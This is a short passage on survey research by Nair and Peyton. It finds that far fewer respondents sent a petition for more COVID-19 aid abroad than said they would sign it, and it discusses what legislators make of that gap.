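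People who say they support an agreement may do little to defend it. Nair and Peyton asked respondents whether they would sign a petition for Congress to spend more on COVID-19 assistance abroad. In the group that saw no message, 38% said yes. Across the survey, only about one in six of those who said they would sign followed the link to send the petition. Some may have opened the link in a way the researchers could not detect, but a senator judging the electoral risk would probably pay more attention to the petitions that arrived.
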